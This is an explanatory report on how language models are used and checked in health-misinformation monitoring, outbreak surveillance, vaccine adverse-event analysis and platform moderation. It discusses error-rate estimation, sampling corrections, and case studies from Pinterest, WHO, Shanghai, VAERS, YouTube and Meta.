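Suppose again that a detector flags 3,000 of 100,000 posts. Experts check 500 of the flagged posts and find that 300 (60%) support the myth, so about 1,800 of all flagged posts do. They also read 1,000 of the 97,000 unflagged posts and find that five (0.5%) support it, so the detector missed about 485. The estimated number of supporting posts is 1,800 + 485 = 2,285, and the estimated recall is 1,800 / 2,285, or 79%.

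The estimate is weak because it rests on only five posts. Allowing for chance, the number of missed posts could be between about 160 and 1,130, which puts recall between 61% and 92%. Experts may also overlook some missed posts, because reading 1,000 posts to find five is dull and tiring.

Experts can find more missed posts by reading more of the unflagged posts where misses are likely, such as those that mention both vaccines and autism or scored just below the threshold. The agency then has to give these posts less weight in the calculation, because they had a higher chance of selection. It also has to include some posts that look irrelevant, since a new way of phrasing the myth may contain none of the expected words.

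Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, uses this kind of sampling every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks a given policy. A post's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from the platform's other safety models. The system adds a small constant to the risk score so that every post has some chance of being selected. A language model labels the sampled posts, and the calculation gives less weight to those that were more likely to be selected.

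Pinterest's team reports that labelling with a language model instead of human reviewers was about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper, with decisions of similar quality. The estimates correlated only weakly with the number of confirmed user reports, so counting reports would not have been a good substitute. The paper doesn't give the actual prevalence of any violation because Pinterest keeps those figures confidential.

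Weighting cannot account for posts that had no chance of being selected, such as those on which the four models disagreed in the Reddit cancer study.

### Why a correction doesn't help the person whose post was removed

An agency can estimate the errors in a count and correct the total, but the correction doesn't identify which posts were misclassified. In the example with the rare myth, the detector flagged 1,252 videos, and the correction recovered the true total of 300. A platform that removed all 1,252 would have taken down 997 videos that didn't support the myth, and it couldn't use the correction to work out which ones to restore. Egami and colleagues list the need to classify individual documents among the situations their method doesn't cover.

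Errors can also cancel out in a count. If 6.25% of videos supported the myth, the same detector would wrongly flag as many videos as it missed. The total would be correct without any adjustment, so a moderator who judged the detector by its totals would not notice that 15% of the flagged videos were flagged by mistake.

Platforms can correct some mistakes by restoring posts on appeal. But someone has to notice the mistake and complain, and a post about a current outbreak may be of little use a week later. A platform can also have experts check a random sample of its removals. This would show whether it should keep using the detector or raise the threshold, given the harm each kind of mistake does, but it would help only the people whose posts were sampled.

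Wrong counts do harm too. If a health department mistakes a surge in jokes about a myth for a surge in the myth itself, it may run a campaign that introduces the myth to people who had never heard it. But the department can have experts check the count by reading a few hundred posts before it acts, whereas a platform that removes posts automatically acts on each one before an expert can check it.

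### Comparing groups

The case for tolerating errors in a count depends on the agency knowing the error rates for the posts it is counting. To compare groups, it needs the rates for each group, not just the overall rates.

Suppose 2% of English posts and 2% of Bangla posts about a disease contain false claims. A detector has a specificity of 0.995 in both languages, but its recall is 0.9 in English and 0.4 in Bangla. This gap is realistic, given how many claims small models missed in Bangla. The detector will flag 2.3% of the English posts and 1.3% of the Bangla posts. The agency would conclude that false claims were almost twice as common in English, and might reassign its Bangla-speaking staff. Correcting both figures with the same average recall would not remove the false difference.

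Edwards and colleagues explain that the solution is to estimate the error rates within each group and correct each group separately. This is straightforward but expensive, because every language, region or age group needs its own expert labels. An agency that can afford 1,000 labels might get more reliable comparisons by studying two groups instead of ten.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often uncorrected labels lead to wrong conclusions about groups. They use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a false conclusion, by accident or on purpose, because of the choice of model or instructions.

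The team took 37 labelling tasks from published social-science research, including misinformation detection, and wrote 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts. They tested each hypothesis with human labels and then with labels from 18 models from 2024 and 2025, using several versions of the instructions. They counted a model's result as wrong if only one of the two sets of labels, human or model, showed a statistically significant difference.

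The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%, hardly better than the 53% for randomly assigned labels. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o, for example, found a difference in 26% of the cases where there was none. Where there was a real difference, it missed it 32% of the time and found a significant difference in the wrong direction another 4% of the time.

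Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. Results count as significant if their p-value is below 0.05, so if the p-value is 0.04 with human labels and 0.06 with a model's labels, the model's result counts as a wrong conclusion even though the two are nearly the same. Error rates were highest close to this threshold, at up to about 70%. But the threshold doesn't explain all the errors, because even when GPT-4o's labels correctly showed a difference, the estimate of its size was off by 40% on average.

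Even models that reached an F1 score of 93% on one task led to wrong conclusions half the time. Similarly, in a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. A detector's errors do the most damage when they are more common in one group than the other, and an overall score doesn't show whether they are.

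Expert labels helped a great deal in Baumann and colleagues' tests. With 100 human labels and no model, researchers would have found a false difference about 10% of the time, compared with 30–38% with uncorrected model labels. Statistical corrections, including design-based supervised learning, also greatly reduced false differences, but they increased the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall error rate was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a model.

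This seems to conflict with *PPI++*, which found that a tuned correction is essentially never worse than expert labels alone. The theory behind that finding applies to large samples, while Baumann and colleagues used at most 1,000 labels and tested other corrections. Their test may also have favoured human labels because some datasets had fewer than 2,000 texts, so 1,000 labels covered most of the data. That would never be true for an agency with millions of posts. The safest course is to calculate the result with and without the model's labels and see whether including them narrows the interval.

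Researchers could also abuse their freedom to choose the model and instructions. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination produced a statistically significant one. With only the seven best models, this was still possible for 70%. Someone who wanted to show that a myth was spreading among a particular group could try a few prompts until one gave that result. A health agency can guard against this by choosing its model and instructions before it sees the results, and by publishing every version it tried.

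### Trends over time

Even when a count gets the level wrong, it can show when the true share of posts rises and falls, provided recall and specificity stay constant. The size of the change will still be wrong. With a recall of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.999, a claim that doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% of posts will appear to rise from 0.18% to 0.27%, an increase of only 46%.

The defence fails when the error rates change. Suppose the true share stays at 0.2%, but the detector's specificity slips from 0.999 to 0.997. The observed share rises from 0.27% to 0.47%, so the claim appears 74% more common even though its true share hasn't changed. The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't help if the agency keeps using the old error rates. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation study of pandemic surveillance, notes that the estimator is unbiased only if the test's characteristics are constant.

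A detector's error rates can change even if the agency doesn't change the detector. The provider may update or withdraw the model. Users may invent new code words, which lowers recall. A celebrity's death from kratom could set off thousands of news reports and jokes that mention the drug. If the detector misclassifies these more often than ordinary posts, its false positives will rise just when the agency is watching for a surge.

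For rare claims, these errors mostly push the count up. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a policy and the false-positive rate is also 0.1%, about half of the flags will be wrong and the measured share will be nearly double the true one. Missed posts have a smaller effect, because a detector with a recall of 0.9 lowers the count by at most 10%. Pinterest's team therefore writes its instructions mainly to avoid false positives, as long as recall stays high enough.

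They also check any sudden rise before trusting it. The system labels the same sample again, and experts review the flagged posts that contributed most to the rise. If labelling errors caused the rise, the team measures the error rates again and corrects the figures for the affected days. Otherwise, it normally publishes uncorrected figures and switches to the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. For a claim measured at 0.3%, that threshold would be 0.03%. To be confident that the rate was below it, experts would need to label about 10,000 harmless posts without finding any that the system had wrongly flagged.

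A health agency with a smaller budget could have experts label a few hundred posts from each month, chosen at random from both flagged and unflagged posts. If the detector's precision drops in the month that a claim appears to surge, the surge is probably at least partly an error. When the agency has to change models, it should run the old and new models on the same posts for a while to tell how much of any jump in the count comes from the change.

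## Signals of outbreaks and vaccine harms, and how they are verified

A rise in reports of illness may not mean that more people are ill, even when an agency counts the reports correctly. For example, a television programme about ticks can prompt thousands of viewers to post about old rashes. Epidemiologists call a rise in reports a signal, meaning an unverified indication of a possible problem that someone should investigate.

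Many signals are statistical. *Requirements and Implementation Challenges of Automated Outbreak Detection Systems* (2026), a study of the European Union, describes how software estimates the expected number of cases from past data and produces a signal when the actual number is well above it. A single report, such as a local newspaper's story about an unexplained fever, can also be a signal. Collecting such reports is called event-based surveillance. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) plans to introduce Epi+, a multilingual platform for this work, in 2027. In November 2026, ECDC helped train 40 epidemiologists and technical experts in Rome, according to its *Preparations continue for rollout of new public health surveillance platform* (2026).

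A signal differs from a confirmed event, and a confirmed event may still have no known cause. If twelve people post that they vomited after eating at the same restaurant, their posts are a signal. If interviews and stool tests then show that the twelve had norovirus, the agency has confirmed an outbreak, but it still doesn't know whether they caught the virus from the oysters, from a sick cook or at a party they had all attended the day before.

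### The steps from a signal to a response

Agencies use different names for the steps, and the steps often overlap, but the usual order is as follows.

| Step | Question | What a language model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Does anything look unusual? | Find reports of illness in news, posts or medical records |
| Triage | Is it new, relevant and credible enough to follow up? | Translate reports, group duplicates and rank them |
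| Verification | Is it really happening? | Gather earlier reports and list what is missing |
| Risk assessment | How far could it spread, and how much harm could it do? | Extract findings from research papers |
| Response | What should the agency do? | Draft situation reports |

Verification depends most on people, because it usually requires information that nobody has written down yet. *数智疾控 翻开“十五五”新篇章* (Liu, 2026), a report for China Youth Daily, describes one signal from a clinic in Yichang, Hubei province. In August 2026 a doctor there saw a patient with a fever, a cough and a recent mosquito bite. The doctor suspected a mosquito-borne disease and scanned a QR code on the desk, which sent an alert to the district's disease-control centre in under a minute.

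Staff at the centre phoned the doctor to ask whether the patient had already been treated elsewhere. They then looked for signs of chikungunya and dengue, the two diseases they were most worried about. The patient had no joint pain, muscle pain or rash and had not left the city, and neither disease was spreading locally. A hospital later diagnosed influenza, and the staff closed the case. The doctor was still right to send the alert, because the clinic could not test for either disease.

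Evidence that language models speed up the later steps is still limited. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* describes a randomised trial at Japan's national centre for emerging infections. Five experienced reviewers extracted data from papers about mpox, sometimes with summaries from OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, and sometimes from the papers alone. They were 7.9 minutes faster with the summaries, on tasks that otherwise took about 35 minutes. But they completed only 20 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 minutes slower to 17.3 minutes faster. Euronews' *AI in healthcare* (2026) reports a larger saving in the response to the 2026 Ebola outbreak, where AI cut the time needed to produce a situation report from a day to an hour.

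### What the International Health Regulations require

The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country, make verification a legal duty. A government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international emergency. To decide whether an event qualifies, officials answer four questions:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
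2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government has to notify WHO. A few diseases, such as smallpox, require notification whatever the answers.

Governments sometimes learn of an outbreak late or prefer not to disclose it, so Article 9 lets WHO use reports from other sources, which can include newspapers and social media. WHO must consult the country concerned and try to verify a report before acting on it. Under Article 10, the government then has 24 hours to send at least an initial reply and whatever public-health information it has. If it turns down WHO's offer to help assess the risk, WHO may share what it knows with other countries when the danger is great enough.

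These rules apply whether an analyst or a language model found the report. A false alert can therefore waste more than a few minutes of an analyst's time. If WHO asked governments about every rumour a model picked up, health ministries would spend their time writing denials and might take the next request less seriously. Reports need careful triage before WHO makes a formal request.

### Reading outbreak reports and news

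The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, has been testing language models for outbreak work since early 2024. In exploratory research, AI helped gather scattered information on outbreaks faster than manual review, according to the centre's *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026). As the title suggests, the centre does not consider such tools ready for real surveillance without human oversight.

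The Joint Research Centre's *The Digital Health Perspectives*, published in July 2026, covers several prototypes that use material from Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS). This WHO-led system collects public reports of health threats for analysts around the world. The centre says the language models' weaknesses include inventing facts and adapting slowly to new knowledge.

*An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph* (Consoli, Coletti and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented of the centre's systems. Every day, the system downloads new entries from WHO's Disease Outbreak News, a collection of over 3,000 reports dating back to 1996. Three openly downloadable models read each report and extract the disease, the country, the date and the numbers of cases and deaths. The system keeps the answer that most of the models gave, so if they extract 15, 17 and 15 cases, it records 15.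 Before comparing names, it groups terms that mean the same thing, such as "dengue" and "breakbone fever".

Two of the three models, Mistral-7B-OpenOrca and Zephyr-7B-Beta, are versions of the same small model, Mistral 7B, so they are likely to share some mistakes. Together they can outvote the third, Llama 3 70B, which has ten times as many parameters. If these two always agreed, the vote would be no better than using one of them alone. The system also summarises reports that are too long for the models before extracting information from them, and a summary can omit a number. Replacing the three models with unrelated ones from 2026 would be an easy improvement.

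This system works on reports that WHO has already reviewed, so it is more likely to record a wrong number or date for a real outbreak than to record an outbreak that never happened. Such errors could badly mislead a researcher who used the data to estimate how deadly a disease is, but an official deciding whether to investigate would still have WHO's original text.

News articles are harder to use because nobody has checked them. Paudyal, Deschinkel and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B, a 2024 model, to look for animal disease outbreaks in more than 85,000 articles from 28 European countries. Official tracking systems lag about two weeks behind the start of these outbreaks, and the team hoped local news would be faster. Even if it is, a vet or laboratory would still have to confirm each outbreak before it was announced.

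### A test on posts about pink eye

Conjunctivitis, or pink eye, is a useful test of social media because the United States and many other countries have no routine system for reporting outbreaks of it. In *Use of Large Language Models to Classify Epidemiological Characteristics*, Deiner, Deiner and colleagues (2025) wanted to find outbreaks too small to show up in a count. A parent might post that half a school class has red eyes and two of the children have bleeding in the whites of their eyes. One such post would never cross a statistical threshold, but it could describe acute haemorrhagic conjunctivitis, which spreads quickly.

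The team wrote a program that assembled 1,152 artificial posts from stock phrases about details such as the setting, the symptoms and the germ. Because the program chose the phrases, the team knew the right answers without asking anyone to label the posts. They used these posts to improve their instructions and compare seven language models. They then ran the best models on 370 posts from X (formerly Twitter), 290 from forums and 956 from YouTube. They also asked human raters, including specialists in infectious eye disease, to classify some of these posts.

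The correlation was 0.73 for GPT-4's estimates of how likely an outbreak was and 0.82 for estimates of its size by Mixtral 8x22b, a 2024 open model. GPT-4 did worse at identifying the cause of the illness. Compared with the specialists, its specificity was between 0.83 and 1.00, but its sensitivity ranged from 0.32 to 0.71. It rarely named a cause that the specialists had not, but it missed between 29% and 68% of those they had found. An agency looking for a rare and dangerous form of the disease would want high sensitivity, even at lower specificity, because it can check a wrong alert with a phone call, while a missed one could delay its response by weeks.

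GPT-4's severity ratings agreed more closely with the experts' ratings than the experts' ratings did with one another (an intraclass correlation of 0.69, against 0.38). This doesn't show that GPT-4 judged severity better, because if one expert tends to rate cases as mild and another as severe, ratings that fall in between will agree fairly well with both.

Most of these comparisons measure how well a model reads a post. They can't establish whether a reported outbreak happened, which would require someone to contact the school. New York's health department did this kind of checking in its restaurant pilot by interviewing reviewers and inspecting kitchens. An earlier study by Deiner's team found that GPT-4's average estimates rose during some known epidemics, which is better evidence that the posts reflect real illness. Deiner and colleagues suggest using the models as a first step to alert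 health agencies to small outbreaks for follow-up, and their results support that use. The models tested are old, so an agency planning such a system would need to repeat the test with current ones.

### How BEACON divides the work

The Biothreats Emergence, Analysis and Communications Network (BEACON) already combines language models with human analysts. Boston University developed it with Boston Children's Hospital. AI sifts incoming information, assigns a possible threat level and drafts a summary. Analysts select reports and investigate them. Subject experts can correct the draft and add local context before an analyst publishes it. In its first year, BEACON monitored 181 pathogens in 169 countries, according to Boston University's *Outbreak Tracker, AI Ethics, MLB Success*. Those figures measure the breadth of its coverage and don't show how many outbreaks it missed.

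BEACON's analysts and experts, who work from thirteen countries, help find events as well as correct the software. Nearly half of what BEACON publishes begins with a contribution from an analyst, a partner organisation or a member of the public, according to Boston University. The rest comes mainly from HealthMap, an older system that collects reports from the web. Some of the contributed events might have appeared online later, but web collection alone would probably have found many of them more slowly and missed others, because a language model can't learn of an outbreak from the news if no journalist has noticed it.

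The threat levels need as much checking as the drafts. An editor can see a mistake in a draft, but analysts who start with the highest-rated reports may never open a serious one that the model rated low. Reading a random sample of the low-rated reports each week would show how often the model underrates serious ones.

### Shanghai's search for unexplained pneumonia

Medical records contain better information than social media, and they reach an agency before a patient posts anything. Over 50,000 Chinese medical institutions now use national software that scans their electronic records for signs of infectious disease and prompts doctors to confirm a case. A senior official at China's disease-control agency told reporters in September 2026 that the average time from diagnosis to report had fallen from 5.2 to 3.7 hours.

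The confirmation step removes some errors. At a hospital in Zhejiang province, a reviewer rejected several reports of syphilis because the patients had tested positive only in a routine check before surgery. A confirmed case requires positive results on two different kinds of test.

Shanghai uses records from this software to look for unexplained pneumonia, which is how SARS in 2003 and COVID-19 in 2019 first appeared. Liu calls the city's system an AI agent, but it is unclear whether it uses a large language model. The system applies more than 20 labels to patients, including signs of pneumonia, travel to an affected area, and clusters within a family or workplace. If several people at one address develop unexplained pneumonia around the same time, the system can connect them even if they went to different hospitals with different symptoms. It then alerts a doctor and the disease-control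 centre at the same time.

Between October 2025 and September 2026, the system identified more than 220,000 cases of infectious pneumonia at over 400 institutions and flagged about 1,700 of them as a possible risk to public health. Investigators ruled out unexplained pneumonia in all the flagged cases. Staff usually had a first laboratory result within 24 hours and finished a preliminary investigation in three days on average.

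The workload is manageable, as the system flagged 0.8% of the pneumonia cases, or about five a day in a city of some 25 million people. If each flag had the same independent chance of being real, 1,700 flags without a true one would suggest a precision below about 0.18%, or one true flag in 570. Such low precision is normal for something so rare. If a new pneumonia appeared in Shanghai once a decade and the system caught it, investigators would still have followed up nearly 18,000 flags to find it.

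Some of those flags were probably useful anyway. Doctors often rule out unexplained pneumonia by finding the cause, and if the cause is an unusual but known infection, the patient may get better treatment.

The figures don't show the system's recall. If there was no outbreak to find, a system that would catch every outbreak and one that would catch none could have produced the same record. The record also doesn't prove that there was no outbreak. Suppose there was a 2% chance of a hidden cluster somewhere in the city before the search. If the system and its investigators would find four out of five such clusters, a year without a confirmed one lowers that chance to about 0.4%. The chance is still 1.6% if they would find only one in five.

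The comparison with earlier outbreaks also makes the system look better than it is. In 2024, while Shanghai was still setting it up, closing a case took an average of seven days from the discovery of a risk, compared with 25 days for one bird-flu outbreak in 2013. But a real outbreak takes longer to close than a false alarm, which ends when the test results come back, because it also requires tracing contacts, treating patients and waiting for new infections to stop.

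The city could measure recall by running the system on records from the start of a real outbreak, after removing anything doctors learned later. It could also add invented patients to a test copy of the data, or check whether the system flags rare pneumonias that doctors diagnosed by other means, such as those caught from birds. None of these tests is perfect. For example, the people who chose the 20 labels knew how SARS and COVID-19 began, so the system would detect a replay of those outbreaks more easily than the next outbreak, which may not look like pneumonia in a family.

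### Why vaccine reports can't establish a cause

The United States set up the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) in 1990 to find safety problems that appear after regulators approve a vaccine. Anyone can submit a report without having it verified first. The CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) run the system together.

A VAERS report records a health problem that occurred after a vaccination, and many such problems are coincidental. Suppose an illness affects 10 in every 100,000 people a year, and a million people get a new vaccine. Even if the vaccine is harmless, about 12 of them will develop the illness within six weeks. If doctors report half of these cases, VAERS will receive about six reports.

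Now suppose the number of reports doubles to 12. The vaccine might have doubled the number of cases, with doctors still reporting half of them. Or the number of cases might be unchanged, and doctors might have started reporting all of them after a news story about the illness. The database alone isn't enough to tell which happened. It also doesn't record how many people were vaccinated, so a vaccine can look dangerous just because it is widely used.

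Analysts can partly make up for the missing total by comparing vaccines with each other. If 20 of 1,000 reports about one vaccine mention fainting (2%) and 100 of 10,000 reports about all the others do (1%), the proportional reporting ratio is 2. A high ratio is a reason to investigate, but it isn't evidence that the vaccine caused the fainting. Teenagers often faint after injections of any kind, so a vaccine given mainly to teenagers will have a high ratio whatever it contains.

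To test whether a vaccine caused an illness, researchers need a comparison. They can use medical records to compare vaccinated people with similar unvaccinated people, or compare the weeks after a person's vaccination with other weeks in the same person's life. VAERS is useful for finding possible harms to investigate. Its reports drew attention to a rare clotting disorder after the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine, and to rare heart inflammation after the mRNA vaccines, particularly in younger males. Such signals are easier to detect when the illness is otherwise very rare or concentrated in one group.

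### The US government's planned tool

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is developing a generative AI tool to find patterns in VAERS and propose hypotheses about the negative effects of vaccines, according to *Health Department Will Mine Unverified Vaccine Injury Claims With New AI Tool*, a Wired story reprinted by Mother Jones. HHS had not deployed the tool by early 2026, when the department published its list of AI uses for 2025.

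The project began in December 2023, under the previous administration, with a narrower purpose. HHS's *LLM-Assisted VAERS Analyses*, an earlier entry in the department's list, describes a tool that would let FDA reviewers search the database with their own questions and get customised results. HHS classed it as affecting neither people's rights nor their safety. That classification is reasonable for a better search function, but harder to defend for a tool whose hypotheses could influence which vaccines the government recommends.

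Critics mainly worry about what the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., might do with the results. Kennedy has long criticised vaccines, has removed several from the list recommended for all children, and claims that VAERS hides the true rate of side effects. Paul Offit, a paediatrician and former government vaccine adviser, describes the system as "noisy" and suited at best to generating hypotheses. Leslie Lenert, who used to run the CDC's centre for public-health informatics, worries that some people at the FDA already use it for more than that. In a memo to staff, Vinay Prasad, who headed the FDA centre responsible for vaccines, reportedly blamed the COVID-19 vaccine, without citing evidence, for at least ten children's deaths that appeared in VAERS. More than a dozen former FDA commissioners objected publicly.

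Nobody needed a language model to write that memo, and anti-vaccine activists had misused VAERS for years before it. But a tool that produces hypotheses with little effort would make misuse easier. If analysts tested 1,000 vaccine-symptom pairs in which the two were unrelated, about 50 would pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance by chance. Someone could publish the most alarming of them with a fluent explanation of how the vaccine might cause the symptom, and most readers couldn't know about the other 950.

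There is still a good case for building such tools. Much of the useful detail in a VAERS report is in the free text, where one person writes "myocarditis" and another writes that their chest hurts when they lie down. Government scientists have used older language software on these reports for several years, so Lenert finds the move to large language models unsurprising. Jesse Goodman, an infectious-disease physician at Georgetown University, thinks these models could detect unknown safety problems. Goodman also expects "a lot of false alerts" and says that people who understand vaccines, statistics and the models' weaknesses will have to investigate them. The CDC has lost many staff, so it may not have enough people with this expertise.

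On balance, a tool that helps reviewers search VAERS is worth having, but a tool that generates hypotheses is worth having only if the government also funds studies to test them. HHS could reduce the risk of misuse by deciding in advance what evidence officials need before acting on a hypothesis, and by publishing failed hypotheses as well as successful ones.

A language model can also help with verification. *AI-Generated Investigation Guidance for Vaccine Adverse Event Surveillance* (Son, 2026) describes Vax-Beacon (unrelated to Boston University's network), which checks a VAERS report for the evidence investigators would need and lists what is missing while they can still obtain it. For suspected heart inflammation, it might recommend a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The language model handles the free text, and ordinary code then applies WHO's rules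 for judging whether a vaccine was responsible, so the same findings always lead to the same classification.

Son tried the system on 100 selected reports of heart inflammation. It classified 45 as consistent with a reaction to the vaccine and 27 as coincidental. Another 7 had conflicting evidence, and 21 didn't contain enough information to classify. Because Son chose the reports, the 45% is not an estimate of how often vaccines cause the reported illness. Two field epidemiologists rated the guidance 4.33 out of 5 on average and thought it would reduce their workload by 30–50%. Those are opinions about usefulness, so the next test should measure whether investigators who follow the guidance reach the right conclusion more often than those without it.

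## What platforms do when a health claim is flagged

A platform can respond to a flagged post in many ways, from adding it to a count to closing the writer's account. A wrong flag does almost no harm if the post is only counted, but it can end someone's business if the account is closed. Much of the evidence on these responses comes from Meta and YouTube and covers all their rules together, so it shows how moderation goes wrong better than it shows how often it goes wrong for health posts.

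### Seven responses and what a wrong flag costs

| Response | Cost of a wrong flag to the speaker | Cost to the audience |
|---|---|---|
| Count the post in a study | None, if the study names nobody | A slightly wrong statistic |
| Send it to a reviewer | None, if the post stays up meanwhile | Other posts wait longer for review |
| Show a note written by users | A public correction they didn't deserve | Some readers believe the note |
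| Add the platform's own label | The same, with the platform's authority behind it | Some readers distrust sound advice |
| Reduce its reach | Fewer readers, often for no visible reason | Most people never see the post |
| Remove it | The post and the discussion under it | Nobody can see it |
| Penalise the account | Possibly every post, contact and customer | Everything else the person published |

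The order is approximate. Reduced reach may hardly matter to a celebrity, but for a new clinic with 200 followers it can be as bad as removal. It is also harder to contest, because people who don't know a platform has demoted their post have no reason to appeal.

Platforms often combine responses. When one of Meta's outside fact-checkers rates a post false, Meta labels it and may also demote it, stop recommending it and refuse to run it as an advert. A note written by users has none of these effects, and the person who posted the claim gets no strike, according to *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a March 2026 opinion from the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions.

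Sending posts to a reviewer places little burden on speakers but takes the platform a lot of time. In the earlier example of a rare myth, a detector flagged 1,252 of 100,000 videos, and 255 of those supported the myth. At three minutes a video, checking every flag would take about 63 hours, and the 255 videos would stay up until a reviewer reached them.

An account penalty can harm a user far more than losing the post that led to it. In March 2026 Meta told Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal and has nearly a million followers, that it would delete her accounts for fraud and deception. A week later it rejected her appeal and told her she couldn't request another. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the ban as wrongful and the appeal as automated. Meta replied that its older tools, not its new AI, had banned the five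 accounts the New York Times had asked about, which may be true but doesn't explain why Hanson's appeal failed.

### YouTube's automated removals in 2020

YouTube's detectors normally send most suspicious videos to human reviewers, who clear millions of them every quarter. When the pandemic kept many reviewers at home, the company had to either remove only what the remaining staff could check or let software remove videos without human review. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose to rely on software, knowing that it would take down some harmless videos.

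YouTube removed about 11.4 million videos in the second quarter of 2020, more than double the number in the first. It deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. Creators appealed about 325,000 removals, according to the International Business Times' *YouTube Escalates Automated Content Moderation, Bans Thousands Of Innocent Videos*. YouTube reinstated half of those videos, roughly 160,000.

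Half of all removals weren't necessarily wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The reinstated videos were 1.4% of those removed, which is closer to a minimum error rate. If YouTube had also been wrong about one in ten of the videos whose creators didn't appeal, the true error rate would have been about 11%.

The change between quarters is more informative. Appeals doubled and so did the share that succeeded, so YouTube reinstated about four times as many videos while removing a little over twice as many. Removals had probably become less accurate, although YouTube had also assigned more staff to appeals, and creators may have become more willing to file them.

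YouTube partly made up for mistaken removals by reducing the penalty. A removal usually earns the channel a strike, and YouTube can close a channel that gets several. During this period, YouTube issued no strike when software alone had removed a video, unless it was very confident that the video broke the rules.

YouTube's figures cover all of the site's rules and don't list health claims separately. The software was also older than today's language models, which would probably make fewer mistakes. But a company that removes videos without checking them still can't count its mistakes from appeals alone.

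### Instagram's removal of a breast-cancer post

In October 2020, during Brazil's Pink October women's-health campaign, an Instagram user posted a pink image with eight photographs of breast-cancer symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. An automated nudity detector run by Facebook (now Meta) removed the post. The company's rules expressly allowed nipples in posts about breast-cancer awareness, but the software failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared in the image in Portuguese.

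The user appealed to Facebook without success and then to the Oversight Board. Facebook restored the post in early December, after the Board had selected the case, and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* rejects that argument. The post was down during the campaign it was made for, so restoring it couldn't undo the harm. Facebook had also learned of its mistake only because the Board took up the case.

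The Board applied the human-rights test for limits on expression, which requires a restriction to be the least intrusive one that achieves its purpose. It accepted that platforms need automation to find violations, and that software may have to act at once against child-abuse images or intimate pictures shared without consent. It considered automated removal disproportionate for ordinary nudity, which was less urgent, unless the company audited its decisions and let people appeal to a human.

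Besides any checks for false health claims, health posts have to pass all of a platform's other filters. These often flag the content that makes a post useful, such as a picture of a symptom. An agency that publishes sexual-health advice or photographs of a rash could have a post removed even if every statement in it is correct.

In July 2021, Facebook improved its software's ability to read text in images. As a result, 2,500 more items went to human reviewers instead of being removed automatically over 30 days in early 2023, according to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*. The company gave the Board a figure of 1,000 for a period that began about three weeks later. Neither figure measures how many of those items the reviewers left up.

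In October and November 2024, Meta mistakenly removed fifteen more posts about breast cancer, including drawings that explained self-examination and pictures of mastectomy scars. It restored all of them once the Board asked about them. We can't tell from these cases how common such errors are, since they come only from users who went through Meta's appeals process and then appealed to the Board.

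A random audit could show how often automated removals are mistaken. In the Brazilian case, the Oversight Board asked Meta to regularly check a representative sample of these removals and reverse the mistakes. The Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) concluded that Meta had never addressed this request. Meta had also declined to guarantee human review of appeals against nudity removals, on the grounds that reviewers already handled most appeals except when capacity was short. Capacity is most likely to be short in an emergency, as it was in 2020.

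### What Meta and YouTube remove now

Early in the pandemic, Meta announced that it would remove false COVID-19 content that posed imminent harm, and label and demote the rest, according to the DC Office of the Attorney General (2024). Meta left the decision about which claims were false and dangerous entirely to public-health authorities. The Oversight Board found that the list of such claims grew to 80, including that the vaccines make people magnetic, and that Meta removed 27 million pieces of content under the policy. If an authority reverses its position, as the CDC later did on its autism page, a platform that relies on it in this way inherits the change.

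In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with notes written by users. Its threshold for removal did not change. According to Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, the company still removes misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes. Its rules single out vaccines as a subject on which it removes harmful health misinformation, and Meta says it consults health organisations before doing so. Adverts face a stricter rule under Meta's *Vaccine Discouragement* policy and can't discourage vaccination at all, even by calling a disease harmless.

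Meta's moderation has changed mainly for false claims below the removal threshold. Suppose someone in Ohio posts that a juice diet cures arthritis. Before 2025, a fact-checker could have rated the post false, and Meta would have labelled and demoted it. Now other users may add a note, but the note doesn't reduce the post's reach. Outside the United States, Meta has reportedly renewed its fact-checkers' contracts for 2026 with less funding.

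YouTube also retired its last separate COVID-19 policies in December 2024. In September 2025 its owner, Alphabet, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that creators whose channels YouTube had closed for repeatedly breaking those policies could apply to return. YouTube's help pages describe a process closer to the one before the pandemic, in which software usually passes a flagged video to a trained person before YouTube acts, and a person reviews appeals.

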